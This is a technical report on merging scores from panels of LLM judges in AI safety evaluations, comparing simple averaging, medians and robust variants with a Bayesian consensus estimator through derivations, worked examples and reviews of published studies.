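# Combining scores from several LLM judges in safety evaluations: Bayesian consensus estimation compared with simple averaging

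## What is being combined, and what a better combination would mean

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful output. Evaluators send the system a set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or questions about medicines, and grade each response for harm. Many evaluators now use other large language models (LLMs) as graders, often several at once, in which case they must combine the grades for each response into one. They usually take a simple average, or a majority vote when the grades are yes or no. A Bayesian consensus estimator, a more elaborate method from forecasting, corrects each grader's systematic error and gives noisier graders less weight. Whether it improves on the average depends on which errors the graders make and on what counts as an improvement.

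### The judges and their grades

An LLM judge, or autograder, is a language model that grades another model's output. The case for using one is mostly practical. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that human grading is expensive and slow, and that the volume of evaluations keeps growing.

Judges return grades in a few formats. The simplest is a one-word verdict. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety across languages, told its judge to answer YES if a response was harmless and NO if it was harmful, and to count refusals and gibberish as harmless. Other judges give a rating, such as the severity levels from 1 to 5 in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as mental-health counsellors. A third format is a score between 0 and 1, as in *LLM Jury*, part of the TruLens software library for evaluating LLM applications.

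Evaluators often convert a finer format into a coarser one, and the cut-off matters. *MHSafeEval* counted a severity of 2 or more as harmful when it compared the judge with two human experts on 100 dialogues. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only fair, at 0.33 to 0.39.

### Why evaluators use panels

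UK AISI lists a few biases in LLM judges that look systematic rather than random. Judges tend to favour output from their own model family, longer output, and output in a particular style. If these biases differ between models, a panel of different models should cancel some of them out.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea. The researchers replaced GPT-4, the standard judge at the time, with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Each model graded independently. The researchers used a majority vote for correct/incorrect verdicts on factual questions. They averaged the 1 to 5 scores on chatbot responses, because three judges on a five-point scale often produce no clear majority.

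The panel's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 on three sets of factual questions, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. It also showed less favouritism than GPT-4, which ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chatbots when human voters had ranked it fourth.

Some of the panel's lead came from GPT-4's weak performance. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone also slightly beat the panel on the third set. More importantly here, the experiment compared a panel with single judges and barely tested how to merge the panel's grades, and none of the tasks concerned safety. More recently, Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that averaging across models and providers consistently beat running one model several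 times.

The most common way to combine judges' scores is to average their probabilities or votes, which treats all judges as equally reliable (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Who can we trust?*). TruLens uses the plain mean by default and also offers a median, a trimmed mean, a majority vote and a weighted mean. None of these built-in options corrects for a judge that always scores too high. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, a panel adopts a grade only when more than half of its judges return it (UK AISI, *Model Grading*).

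### A recent committee

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the way judges' verdicts are combined. It tested a patch meant to restore refusals in open-weight models that later training had made less safe. Three judges, with about 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, each gave a one-word verdict such as "refusal" or "accept", and the majority set the label.

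Across 275,966 graded responses, all three judges agreed on 22.4%. The three pairs of judges agreed on 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2%. Three coin flips would match 25% of the time, and two would match 50%. (The responses come from 15 benchmarks, some of which test general knowledge or needless refusal rather than harm.)

Some of this disagreement may come from invalid labels rather than different views about harm. If every judge always gave one of the two permitted labels, at least two of the three would agree on every response, and the pairwise agreement rates would sum to 100% plus twice the unanimous rate, or 144.8%. They sum to 138.7%. If all four figures cover the same responses, then the judges gave three different answers on about 6% of them, and at least one of those answers was not a permitted label. A smaller audit in the same paper supports this explanation. For 35 of 240 responses to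 HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the "majority" label was based on a single valid vote.

On eight modified versions of a small Llama model, the patch's measured safety gain was 8.5 percentage points under majority voting. Counting a response as safe if any one judge did gave a gain of 26.6 points from the same votes. On four versions of a small Qwen model, the majority labels showed a gain of 3.5 points, while the smallest judge's labels alone showed a loss of 22 (with one outlying model left out). Han and Takahashi chose the majority partly because the any-judge rule inflated the gains. That is a reasonable choice, but they had no human labels to check it against, and they present their percentage points as showing only the direction of the effect.

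*When Safety Speaks a Language* reports a better result, also from a three-judge majority but with larger models. Its labels matched human labels about 94% of the time on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. The two papers aren't cleanly comparable, though, because agreement with humans and agreement between judges are different quantities.

### A model of the judge

To say what a merge should correct, we need a description of how a judge's score relates to the truth. The one used throughout is:

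score = offset + slope × true score + noise

In symbols, judge j gives response i the score yᵢⱼ = βⱼ + αⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ, where the noise εᵢⱼ has mean zero and variance σⱼ². The estimator comes from a forecasting paper, *Bayesian Consensus* (Nagpal, Tillman and colleagues, 2020), which used nearly the same model for flu forecasts and company earnings. *Bayesian Consensus* sorted instruments into "good" ones, centred on the true value, and "bad" ones, centred on α times the true value plus β, with a different noise variance. Here each judge has its own α, β and σ².

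In an invented example, a user writes that her heart tablets make her dizzy, and the chatbot tells her to stop taking them today, without mentioning a doctor. This reply has a true score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). A second, milder reply has a true score of 0.2. Three judges grade both replies.

| Judge | Offset β | Slope α | Noise (standard deviation σ) | Expected score, mild reply (θ = 0.2) | Expected score, bad reply (θ = 0.6) | Actual score, bad reply |
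|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The true score θ is the quantity the judges are meant to measure. Nobody observes it directly, so in practice evaluators use a careful human label instead, and any error in that label carries over into every estimate based on it.

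The offset β is the judge's bias, meaning the average score it gives to a response whose true score is zero. Judge B, for example, gives entirely harmless replies about 0.2. If the slope is 1, β is also how far the judge's scores are above or below the true scores on average. With any other slope, that gap changes along the scale.

The slope α is how much the judge's score changes when the true score changes by one. The two replies' true scores differ by 0.4. Judge A's scores for them differ by 0.40 on average, and judge C's by only 0.16. Judge C compresses all its scores into the lower half of the scale, but it isn't exactly lenient, since it scores harmless replies above zero.

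Noise is the part of a judge's score that offset and slope don't explain. Judge C's expected score for the bad reply is 0.34 and its actual score is 0.20, so the noise on that reply is −0.14. Some noise is random. UK AISI warns that at default settings the grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. Noise also includes errors that repeat, for example if judge C reacts to the word "tablets" in the same way every time. Rerunning a judge or setting its sampling temperature to zero doesn't remove these repeated errors.

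The formula can be adapted to the other grade formats, though they don't fit it naturally. Subtracting 1 from a 1 to 5 rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a 0 to 1 scale, but this assumes the steps between ratings are about equal. For yes/no verdicts on responses that are either harmful (1) or harmless (0), the offset is the judge's false-alarm rate, and the offset plus the slope is the share of harmful responses the judge catches.

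### Two kinds of unequal noise

Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its variance is unequal, and with a panel this can mean two things that call for different remedies.

Noise can differ between judges. In the table, judge C's standard deviation is three times judge A's on every response, which is a reason to give judge C less weight. The formula above covers this kind of difference, since σⱼ² varies only by judge.

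Noise can also differ between items. A flat refusal is easy to grade, while half-hedged medical advice is hard for every judge. Han and Takahashi found more unanimous labels on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended safety and cyber-security prompts. If all the judges get noisier together on a hard item, the evaluator should be less sure about that item but has no reason to shift weight from one judge to another.

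The formula makes two more assumptions that fit real judges poorly. First, it gives each judge one offset and one slope for all content, but judges do worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit content such as violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Second, its simplest form treats the judges' noise as independent, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

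### Four meanings of "beat"

A claim that one merge beats another can mean at least four things:

- Smaller error per item. The merged scores lie closer to the true scores, for instance in mean squared error. This matters when someone will read the individual scores as amounts of harm.
- Better ranking. The merged scores put responses, or whole AI systems, in an order closer to the true one. Only the order counts here.
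- Fewer wrong decisions at a harm threshold. The merged score falls on the right side of a cut-off more often. Attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that count as successful, is built from such decisions. Misses and false alarms usually have different costs, so they need separate counts.
- More accurate stated uncertainty. If the method attaches 90% intervals to its scores, about 90% of them contain the true score.

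Published comparisons often cover only one of these. Qian and colleagues estimate each judge's reliability from pairwise comparisons of texts, and their method consistently outperforms averaging. But it ranks summaries and other generated text by quality, so the result is little evidence of whether a score of 0.6 is accurate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is concerned about threshold errors. It describes the evaluator error rates in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

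Even in the toy example, the same method can be better in one sense and worse in another. The raw average of judges A, B and C has an expected value of 0.10 + 0.73θ. Subtracting 0.10 and dividing by 0.73 corrects this, so that the result equals θ on average. The ranking stays the same, because every score goes through the same increasing function.

Now suppose all the responses are borderline, with true scores spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and the harm threshold is 0.5. A response with a true score of 0.52 has an expected raw average of 0.48, so its raw average falls below the threshold more often than not. Over the whole batch, the repaired average makes fewer wrong decisions than the raw average and ranks the responses equally well, but its error per item is larger because dividing by 0.73 also magnifies the noise. If the judges' noise is independent, the typical (root-mean-square)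 error at a true score of 0.5 is about 0.065 for the raw average and 0.075 for the repaired one.

Stated uncertainty is another separate matter, and the spread of the panel's scores is not a reliable guide to it. Much of the spread in 0.63, 0.72 and 0.20 comes from differences in the judges' offsets and slopes, which an evaluator who knew those values could remove. An error that all three judges share would not show up in the spread.

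## What a simple average does well and where it fails

Averaging the scores reduces the errors that differ from judge to judge but not the errors the judges share. A short derivation shows how much of each remains.

### The error of an average

Take one response with true score θ and a panel of m judges. Judge j misses θ by a fixed gap, bⱼ = βⱼ + (αⱼ − 1)θ, which comes from its offset and slope, plus its noise εⱼ. The average therefore misses θ by the mean gap plus the mean noise. If the judges' noise is independent, the expected squared error is

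mean squared error = (mean gap)² + (mean noise variance) / m

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, because independent noise partly cancels. The first term doesn't contain m at all.

For the bad reply about heart tablets (θ = 0.6), judges A, B and C have gaps of 0, +0.08 and −0.26, so the mean gap is −0.06 and its square is 0.0036. Their noise variances are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0225, which give the average a noise variance of 0.0031. The average's typical error is the square root of the sum of these two terms, or 0.082. Alone, the three judges would have typical errors of 0.05, 0.094 and 0.30. The average is more accurate than B and C but less accurate than A, so it is a sensible choice for an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is the most accurate.

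Averaging cancels opposite offsets, so two judges with slopes of 1 and offsets of +0.2 and −0.2 have a mean gap of zero. An offset that all the judges share remains, however many judges the evaluator adds. If every judge has an offset of +0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.15, the typical error is 0.132 with three judges, 0.112 with nine and 0.101 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.1. Nagpal and colleagues prove a version of this for their "good" and "bad" instruments. As the number of bad instruments grows, the average converges on the bad instruments' distorted value, α times the truth plus β.

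Slope errors are harder to spot because the gap they cause changes with θ. The average of A, B and C is correct in expectation at θ = 0.375, but it is too high for milder responses and too low for worse ones. An evaluator who compared only the panel's mean score with the human mean on responses centred near θ = 0.375 would miss the error.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured how far 16 language models scored above or below the reference ratings on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses rated from 1 to 5. The last column below is the plain mean of the 16 models' figures, which shows how far their errors cancel.

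| Attribute | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Mean of 16 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.57 | +0.65 | +0.09 |
| Honesty | −0.54 | +0.73 | +0.26 |
| Instruction following | −0.89 | +0.57 | −0.23 |
| Truthfulness | −0.80 | +0.52 | −0.08 |

Averaging the 16 judges' scores cancels most of their errors on truthfulness but not on honesty, where 12 of them score too high. A small panel can do much worse than the full set. For example, averaging only Mistral Large, Magistral Small and Gemma 4B would overrate honesty by about 0.7. These ratings measure quality rather than harm. The reference ratings also came from GPT-4, so some of the shared gap may be GPT-4's error. Still, the same 16 judges lean in opposite directions on different attributes, which is a reason not to assume that a varied panel's errors will cancel.

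### What equal weights cost

Suppose five judges have no offset or slope error and differ only in noise, with variances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. The average of their scores has variance (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 25 = 0.32.

The best weights are proportional to one over each judge's noise variance. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general formula, which for independent noise reduces to

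weight of judge j = (1/σⱼ²) / (sum of 1/σᵢ² over all judges)

and the merged score then has variance 1 / (sum of 1/σᵢ²). Here the sum is 4.25, so each quiet judge gets a weight of 0.235, the noisy one gets 0.059, and the variance is 0.235. The average's variance is 36% higher, and its typical error about 17% higher.

Dropping the noisy judge and averaging the other four gives a variance of 0.25. This achieves more than four fifths of the available gain, and the evaluator only has to know which judge is noisy.

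If all the judges have the same variance, the best weights are equal, so weighting gains nothing over a simple average. When the variances differ, Kantorovich's inequality limits how much worse the simple average can be. If the noisiest judge has at most twice the variance of the quietest, the simple average's variance is at most 12.5% above that of the best weighted average, whatever the size of the panel. At a ratio of four, the limit is 56%. Modest differences in noise therefore matter little, but one very noisy judge can make the simple average much less precise than the best weighted one.

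Inverse-variance weights can also increase the error when applied to raw scores. Judges A and B have equally low noise, so each gets a weight of 0.47, and C gets 0.05. But B scores the milder reply (θ = 0.2) 0.16 too high on average, so giving B more weight raises the typical error from 0.072 to 0.082. The judges' offsets and slopes should therefore be corrected before their scores are weighted.

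### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have compared these two approaches for over fifty years. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review this literature in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple combinations often outperform more complicated weighting schemes that should do better in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and the estimates are noisy. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supported this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier empirical study, and Claeskens and colleagues supplied the theory.

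Two judges are enough to see how it works. Let their noise variances be 1 and 2, with no offset or slope error. The best weight on the first judge is 2/3, which gives a variance of 0.667. Any other weight w gives

variance = 0.667 + 3 × (w − 2/3)²

Equal weights are 1/6 away from the optimum, which adds 0.083 to the error. An estimated weight also adds error, whether it is too high or too low. If it typically misses by more than 1/6, as it would with estimates of 0.45 in one sample and 0.88 in another, the simple average is more accurate. This calculation assumes that the weight is estimated from separate data. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the evaluator estimates it from the same scores it will merge, the merged score can be biased even when every input is unbiased.

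Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, turn this into a rule that an evaluator can use. With T past outcomes, and under conditions favourable to estimation, the expected benefit of estimated weights is roughly

(variance of the average − variance with the best weights) − (outcome noise + variance with the best weights) × (m − 1) / T

For a panel of judges, T is the number of human-labelled responses and the outcome noise is the variance of the error in the human labels. Setting the benefit to zero gives the number of labels at which estimated weights start to pay:

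| Noise variances of five judges | Variance of the average | Variance with the best weights | Break-even, perfect labels | Break-even, label noise variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 0.320 | 0.235 | 11 | 58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.214 | 150 | 850 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | never | never |

The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the 11 is rough. But the pattern is clear enough: a few dozen labels can be enough to catch one terrible judge, and several hundred may be too few to fine-tune the weights of five similar ones. (Labels for estimating offsets are a separate matter, which comes later.)

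Elliott and Liao also tested estimated weights on real forecasters. They took forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and formed all 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast the same 40 or more quarters. On the data used to fit them, the estimated weights were always more accurate than the average, because they were chosen to minimise error on those data. On new data, the average was more accurate in about half of the groups. Comparing merging rules on the same labels used to set the weights will therefore always favour weighting.

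The survey forecasters were all about equally accurate, which is when weighting helps least. A panel of LLM judges that mixes a 4-billion-parameter model with a 600-billion-parameter one may vary more in accuracy, so the forecasting result may not fully carry over.

Claeskens and colleagues assume that every forecast is unbiased, as do Elliott and Liao. Their results are evidence against fine-tuning weights, but they don't show whether correcting offsets helps. Wang and colleagues cite work from 1984 that recommended adding a constant to the weighting regression to correct the overall offset, even when the individual forecasts look unbiased.

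Estimated weights sometimes beat a simple average. In the M4 forecasting competition, a simple average came third on yearly series, while a method that learned its weights from features of the series came second overall. That method learned its weights from the whole collection of series, which gave it far more data than a single series offers, so its success fits the estimation-error explanation.

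Evaluators can also use a method between equal weights and fully estimated ones. Smith and Wallis support the common advice to estimate only each forecaster's error variance and ignore the correlations, which leaves fewer numbers to get wrong. Another option is to blend estimated weights with equal ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 13 predictors of American stock returns, estimating the proportions from the data. One month ahead, the blend beat the benchmark even where neither equal weights nor estimated weights did. At horizons of a year or more, other methods with estimated weights did better.

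### Medians, trimmed means and RoPoLL

The median and the trimmed mean need no labels either. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, so with three judges it is the same as the median. For yes/no verdicts, the median of an odd-sized panel is the majority vote.

These rules limit the effect of one extreme score. Judges A, B and C gave the bad reply 0.63, 0.72 and 0.20. The mean is 0.52 and the median is 0.63, which is closer to the true 0.6. But the median is noisier when no score is far off. With three equally good judges and independent, normally distributed noise, its variance is about 35% higher than the mean's. Forecasters haven't settled which is better. Wang and colleagues cite studies in favour of each, and one that found no significant difference.

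A median also doesn't cancel offsets the way a mean does. If three judges have slopes of 1 and offsets of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, their mean offset is zero, but with little noise the median is about 0.2 too high on every response.

Acharya and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, make the strongest case against the average. In their model, each judge is normally unbiased but fails with some probability, and a failed score can come from any distribution at all. The failures they have in mind include a judge that refuses to grade, a judge that gives everything top marks, and a parser (the code that extracts the score from the judge's text) that records zero when it can't read the output. If judge j fails with probability pⱼ and its failed scores average μⱼ, the bias of the panel's average is

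(1/m) × sum of pⱼ(μⱼ − θ)

From this they conclude that a single failing judge can shift the average without limit, and that adding judges doesn't help. In the proof, the failing judge's score is off by an amount proportional to the number of judges, m, which cancels the division by m in the average.

This can't happen on a bounded rating scale. Acharya and colleagues define scores as lying between 0 and a maximum K, so μⱼ can be at most K away from θ, and the bias can be at most K times the panel's mean failure rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, if one judge in three fails 10% of the time, the bias is at most 0.033. If that judge is one of ten, the bias is at most 0.01, so adding judges helps if they are sound, but not if they fail just as often and in the same direction.

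A bounded bias can still make an individual grade badly wrong. One failed score in a panel of three can move the average by up to a third of the scale, which is easily enough to move a response across a harm threshold. The median is not always safer. If the parser had recorded judge A's 0.63 as zero, the mean would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.31, and the median from 0.63 to 0.20. With three judges, the median withstands one failed score only if the other two scores are both close to the truth.

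RoPoLL, the proposed replacement for the average, is the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. It differs from an ordinary median when judges rate several attributes, because it can give less weight to a judge whose combination of ratings is unusual even if each rating looks plausible. With one harm score per response and an odd number of judges, it is the same as the ordinary median.

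To test it, Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models on three datasets of response quality, formed panels of three, and replaced up to half of the scores with artificial failures. The results depend heavily on the kind of failure:

- When 30% of scores had each attribute set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, RoPoLL's typical error on one dataset was 1.18, against about 1.45 for the average, on a scale from 0 to 4. This is the paper's 19% improvement.
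- When failed scores became zeros or mirror images of the truth, the two methods stayed within 0.3 of each other. The paper calls this gap negligible, though it is about as wide as the 0.27 gain in the previous case.
- When failed scores were wild numbers far off the scale, the average's error reached 4,951 and RoPoLL's 9.2. On a scale from 0 to 4, both are useless, and a line of code that rejects impossible scores would prevent the problem.
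- With no artificial failures, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and typically 0.9% higher. With ordinary unbiased noise added, the average was slightly better.

Natural failures were much rarer than the artificial ones. The parser failed on 0.6% of outputs on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although it failed on 33% of the smallest model's outputs on the second. Evaluators can detect most of these failures, so rerunning the judge or marking the score as missing is better than recording a zero and relying on the median to limit its effect. RoPoLL assumes that judges are unbiased when they work properly, so it does not correct a judge that always scores 0.2 too high. The RoPoLL paper notes that evaluators could calibrate the judges before applying the method.

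### When the average is the right choice

If every judge grades every response, the average needs no offset correction for ranking, because the judges' offsets add the same constant to each merged score. If some grades are missing, the added amount can differ between responses. Without judge B's grade, the expected average for the bad reply falls from 0.54 to 0.47, so the reply would rank below an equally harmful one that all three judges had graded.

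For estimating the amount of harm or making decisions at a threshold, the average is a good choice only if the panel's mean gap is small across the relevant range of scores. Checking this requires some human labels. If the gap is about the same across that range, subtracting a constant from the average corrects it without estimating anything for each judge.

Equal weights are hard to improve on when the judges' noise variances are within a factor of about two of each other, or when there are too few labels to measure the differences. If the noise is correlated, equal weights are exactly optimal when the sum of a judge's variance and its covariances with the other judges is the same for every judge. Wang and colleagues also recommend the average when conditions change between the data used to set the weights and the data they are applied to. This happens in safety evaluations whenever the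 labelled responses come from an older model, or from a different kind of harm, than the responses to be graded.

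## How the Bayesian consensus estimator works

The Bayesian consensus estimator is easiest to derive by supposing, for now, that the evaluator knows every judge's α, β and σ exactly.

### Deriving the formula

A single judge's score is y = β + αθ + noise, where θ is the true score, so the corrected score (y − β)/α equals θ on average. Dividing by α also changes the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/α. For example, if a judge has a slope α of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the noise in its corrected scores has a standard deviation of 2. The precision of a corrected score, meaning one over its noise variance, is therefore α²/σ². A judge with a slope of zero has zero precision because its scores don't depend on the true score.

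The estimator also needs a prior, which describes how harmful responses tend to be before anyone grades them. Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and precision λ₀. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability density of each judge's score at a given θ. If the noise is normal and independent between judges, the logarithm of that product is, apart from a constant,

−½ × [λ₀(θ − μ₀)² + Σ (yⱼ − βⱼ − αⱼθ)²/σⱼ²]

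This is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior (the distribution of the true score given the grades) is also normal. Its mean is the value of θ at which the quadratic peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

posterior mean = [λ₀μ₀ + Σ αⱼ(yⱼ − βⱼ)/σⱼ²] / [λ₀ + Σ αⱼ²/σⱼ²]

posterior variance = 1 / [λ₀ + Σ αⱼ²/σⱼ²]

The posterior mean is an average of the corrected scores and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision. If all the assumptions hold, no other way of combining the scores has a smaller mean squared error over responses drawn from the prior. The simple average is the special case in which every judge has a slope of 1, an offset of 0 and the same noise, and the prior is too weak to have any influence.

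The bad reply about heart tablets has a true score of 0.6. With a very weak prior, the formula gives 0.63, while the average of the three raw scores is 0.52. The estimator's typical error on that reply is 0.039, compared with 0.082 for the average and 0.05 for the best single judge.

### Three judges on a scale from 0 to 10

In this second invented example, judges D, E and F grade a response from 0 (harmless) to 10 (most harmful). Earlier responses suggest a prior with mean 3 and variance 9, so λ₀ is 1/9.

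| Source | α | β | σ | Raw score | Corrected score | Precision | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| Judge E | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.875 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Judge F | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 12% |
| Prior | | | | | 3 | 0.11 | 6% |

The numerator is 0.33 + 6 + 4.4 + 1.25 = 11.98 and the denominator is 0.11 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 2.00. The estimate is therefore 5.99, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The average of the raw scores is 5.17. If the evaluator counts a response as harmful above 5.5, this response is harmful by the Bayesian estimate but not by the simple average.

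Most of the difference comes from correcting the scores rather than weighting them. An equally weighted average of the corrected scores is 5.96. Weighting by precision raises it to 6.16, and the prior then lowers it to 5.99.

The verdict is also far from certain, since a normal distribution with mean 5.99 and standard deviation 0.71 has only 75% of its probability above 5.5 and a 90% interval from 4.8 to 7.2. If the model is right, an evaluator calculating an attack success rate can estimate the number of harmful responses in a batch by adding up these probabilities, so that this response counts as 0.75. Counting the estimates above 5.5 is less accurate, because the estimates are less spread out than the true scores.

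### The prior and the ranking

The prior has little influence in this example because its variance is large. With a prior variance of 1 instead of 9, the same three grades would give 5.07, which is below the threshold. A strong prior is appropriate if true scores cluster that tightly around 3, but it pulls the estimates for rare, severe responses towards those for ordinary ones. For a response with a true score of 9, the expected estimate is 8.67 under the weak prior and 6.92 under the strong one. Safety evaluators often care most about severe responses, so a weak prior is the safer default. Using the same prior for every AI system being compared ensures that identical grades produce identical estimates.

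When every judge grades every response, the judges' offsets don't affect the estimator's ranking, just as they don't affect the average's. The estimator can still rank responses differently from the average, because it weights judge j's raw score in proportion to αⱼ/σⱼ², which is 1 for D, 0.8 for E and 0.25 for F. An evaluator who only wants a ranking therefore gains from the estimator only if the judges differ in slope or noise.

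Missing grades are easier to handle with this estimator than with a raw average. When a judge's grade is missing, the evaluator leaves that judge out of both sums. The estimate becomes less certain and moves slightly closer to the prior mean, but losing that judge's offset doesn't make it jump.

### Combining good and bad instruments

Nagpal and colleagues analysed a simpler version of this problem, with m good instruments and n bad ones. They write μ for the true value, σ² for the good instruments' noise variance and σ*² for the bad ones'. They assume that the analyst knows which instruments are bad and knows the α and β that distort the bad readings. They compare four estimators:

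- The naive estimator averages all the readings. By Proposition 1, its bias is n/(m + n) × [(α − 1)μ + β].
- The conservative estimator averages the good readings and discards the rest. It is unbiased, with variance σ²/m.
- The greedy estimator corrects the bad readings by subtracting β and dividing by α, then averages everything with equal weight. It is also unbiased.
- The Bayesian estimator adds the good readings to α times the offset-corrected bad ones and divides the total by m + nα² + λ₀. This gives less weight to instruments with compressed readings. It uses a prior centred on zero, so its expected value is slightly too close to zero, but the bias is negligible when λ₀ is small compared with m.

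The table compares them for two good judges with a noise variance of 1 and three bad judges with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 1. The true score is 5, and the prior has no influence. The last row adds the full formula, which also weights by noise.

| Estimator | Typical error, bad judges' noise variance 1 | Typical error, bad judges' noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Conservative | 0.71 | 0.71 |
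| Greedy | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| Bayesian, equal noise assumed | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Bayesian, weighted by noise | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The remaining propositions explain this pattern. By Proposition 4, the greedy estimator is at least as accurate as the conservative one exactly when

σ*²/σ² ≤ (n/m + 2) × α²

In the table, the limit is 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, so correcting the bad judges and averaging them in does harm even when they are no noisier than the good ones. By Proposition 6, the Bayesian estimator is at least as accurate as the conservative one when

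σ*²/σ² ≤ (n/m) × α² + 2

The limit here is 2.375, so the Bayesian estimator performs better in the first column and worse in the second. (The last lines of the printed proof mistakenly repeat Proposition 4's condition, but the algebra above them leads to the one used here.) Both limits rise with n/m, so enough corrected bad judges will outperform a few good ones.

Proposition 7 compares the Bayesian estimator with the greedy one. It guarantees that the Bayesian estimator is at least as accurate if σ*²/σ² is at most 2 and

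|α| > √(3/2 + √(9/4 + 2m/n))

The right-hand side is never below 1.73, so the proposition applies only to instruments that greatly exaggerate differences. An LLM judge that compresses its scores into part of the scale has a slope below 1. The same algebra works for slopes between 0 and 1, where the Bayesian estimator is more accurate whenever the bad instruments are at least as noisy as the good ones.

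Nagpal and colleagues report that their experiments agree with this analysis. But the closed-form estimator in these propositions assumes that all instruments have equal noise. They derive it with every variance set to 1, then work out how it performs when the variances differ. Including a noisy judge can therefore make the estimate less accurate than leaving that judge out.

When the formula includes the noise variances, adding a judge whose parameters are known can't make the estimate worse on average, because each judge adds α²/σ² to the precision, and this is never negative. For judges D, E and F, the full formula has a typical error of 0.73 if the prior has no influence. Dropping judge F raises the error to 0.78, but keeping F and assuming equal noise raises it to 0.90.

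### The latent-group model

Nagpal and colleagues' second model, built for company earnings, allows the noise to differ between analysts. Their data contain 7,999 analysts, most of whom follow only a few companies, so there is too little history to estimate a separate offset, slope and noise variance for each analyst. They therefore assume that each analyst belongs to one of K hidden groups whose members make similar errors. Group k has its own αₖ, βₖ and σₖ, and the model estimates the probability that each analyst belongs to it. Offset and slope also depend on whether the true value rose or fell since the previous period, because analysts may react differently to good and bad news.

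One group, the anchor, has its slope fixed at 1 and its offset fixed at 0. It represents accurate, unbiased forecasters and helps training converge to a sensible solution. For the other groups, a prior pulls the slopes towards 1 and the offsets towards 0.

The model learns its parameters from past forecasts paired with the values companies later reported. Training can end in a poor local solution, so Nagpal and colleagues restarted it ten times from random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

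To combine new forecasts, the model has to allow for not knowing exactly which group each analyst is in. It does so by Gibbs sampling, a method that draws each unknown in turn while holding the others at their current values:

1. Start from the simple average of the forecasts as a guess at the true value, and note whether that guess is a rise or a fall.
2. Draw a group for each analyst, using the probabilities learned in training.
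3. Given those groups, draw a new guess from the normal posterior. Proposition 8 gives its mean and variance, which are the same as in the formula above with a prior mean of zero.
4. Update the rise-or-fall label, then repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The average of the guesses is the consensus estimate.

Step 2 doesn't use the new forecasts, so an analyst whose behavior suddenly changes keeps the old group probabilities. The same would happen to an LLM judge after its provider updated the model.

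A typical LLM panel has a handful of judges that each grade every response, so the evaluator can give each judge its own parameters if there are enough human labels. Groups are then unnecessary, and the formula for known parameters gives the estimate without sampling. Groups could still be useful for a large pool of judges that each grade only a few responses.

### A mismatch in the training objective

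Anyone who wants to implement the model should not copy its training objective as printed. The model describes forecasts as normal around α × truth + β, so each forecast should contribute this to the log-likelihood:

−(forecast − α × truth − β)²/2σ² − ln σ

The printed objective, weighted by the group probabilities, instead contains

−(α × forecast + β − truth)²/2σ² + ln σ

The sign of ln σ is wrong. Training maximises this quantity, and with this sign a larger σ increases both terms, so only the prior on σ stops it from growing without limit. *Latent Bayesian Inference for Robust Earnings Estimates*, an earlier version of the paper, omits the logarithm, which also rewards a larger σ. These errors may be only in the text and not in the code.

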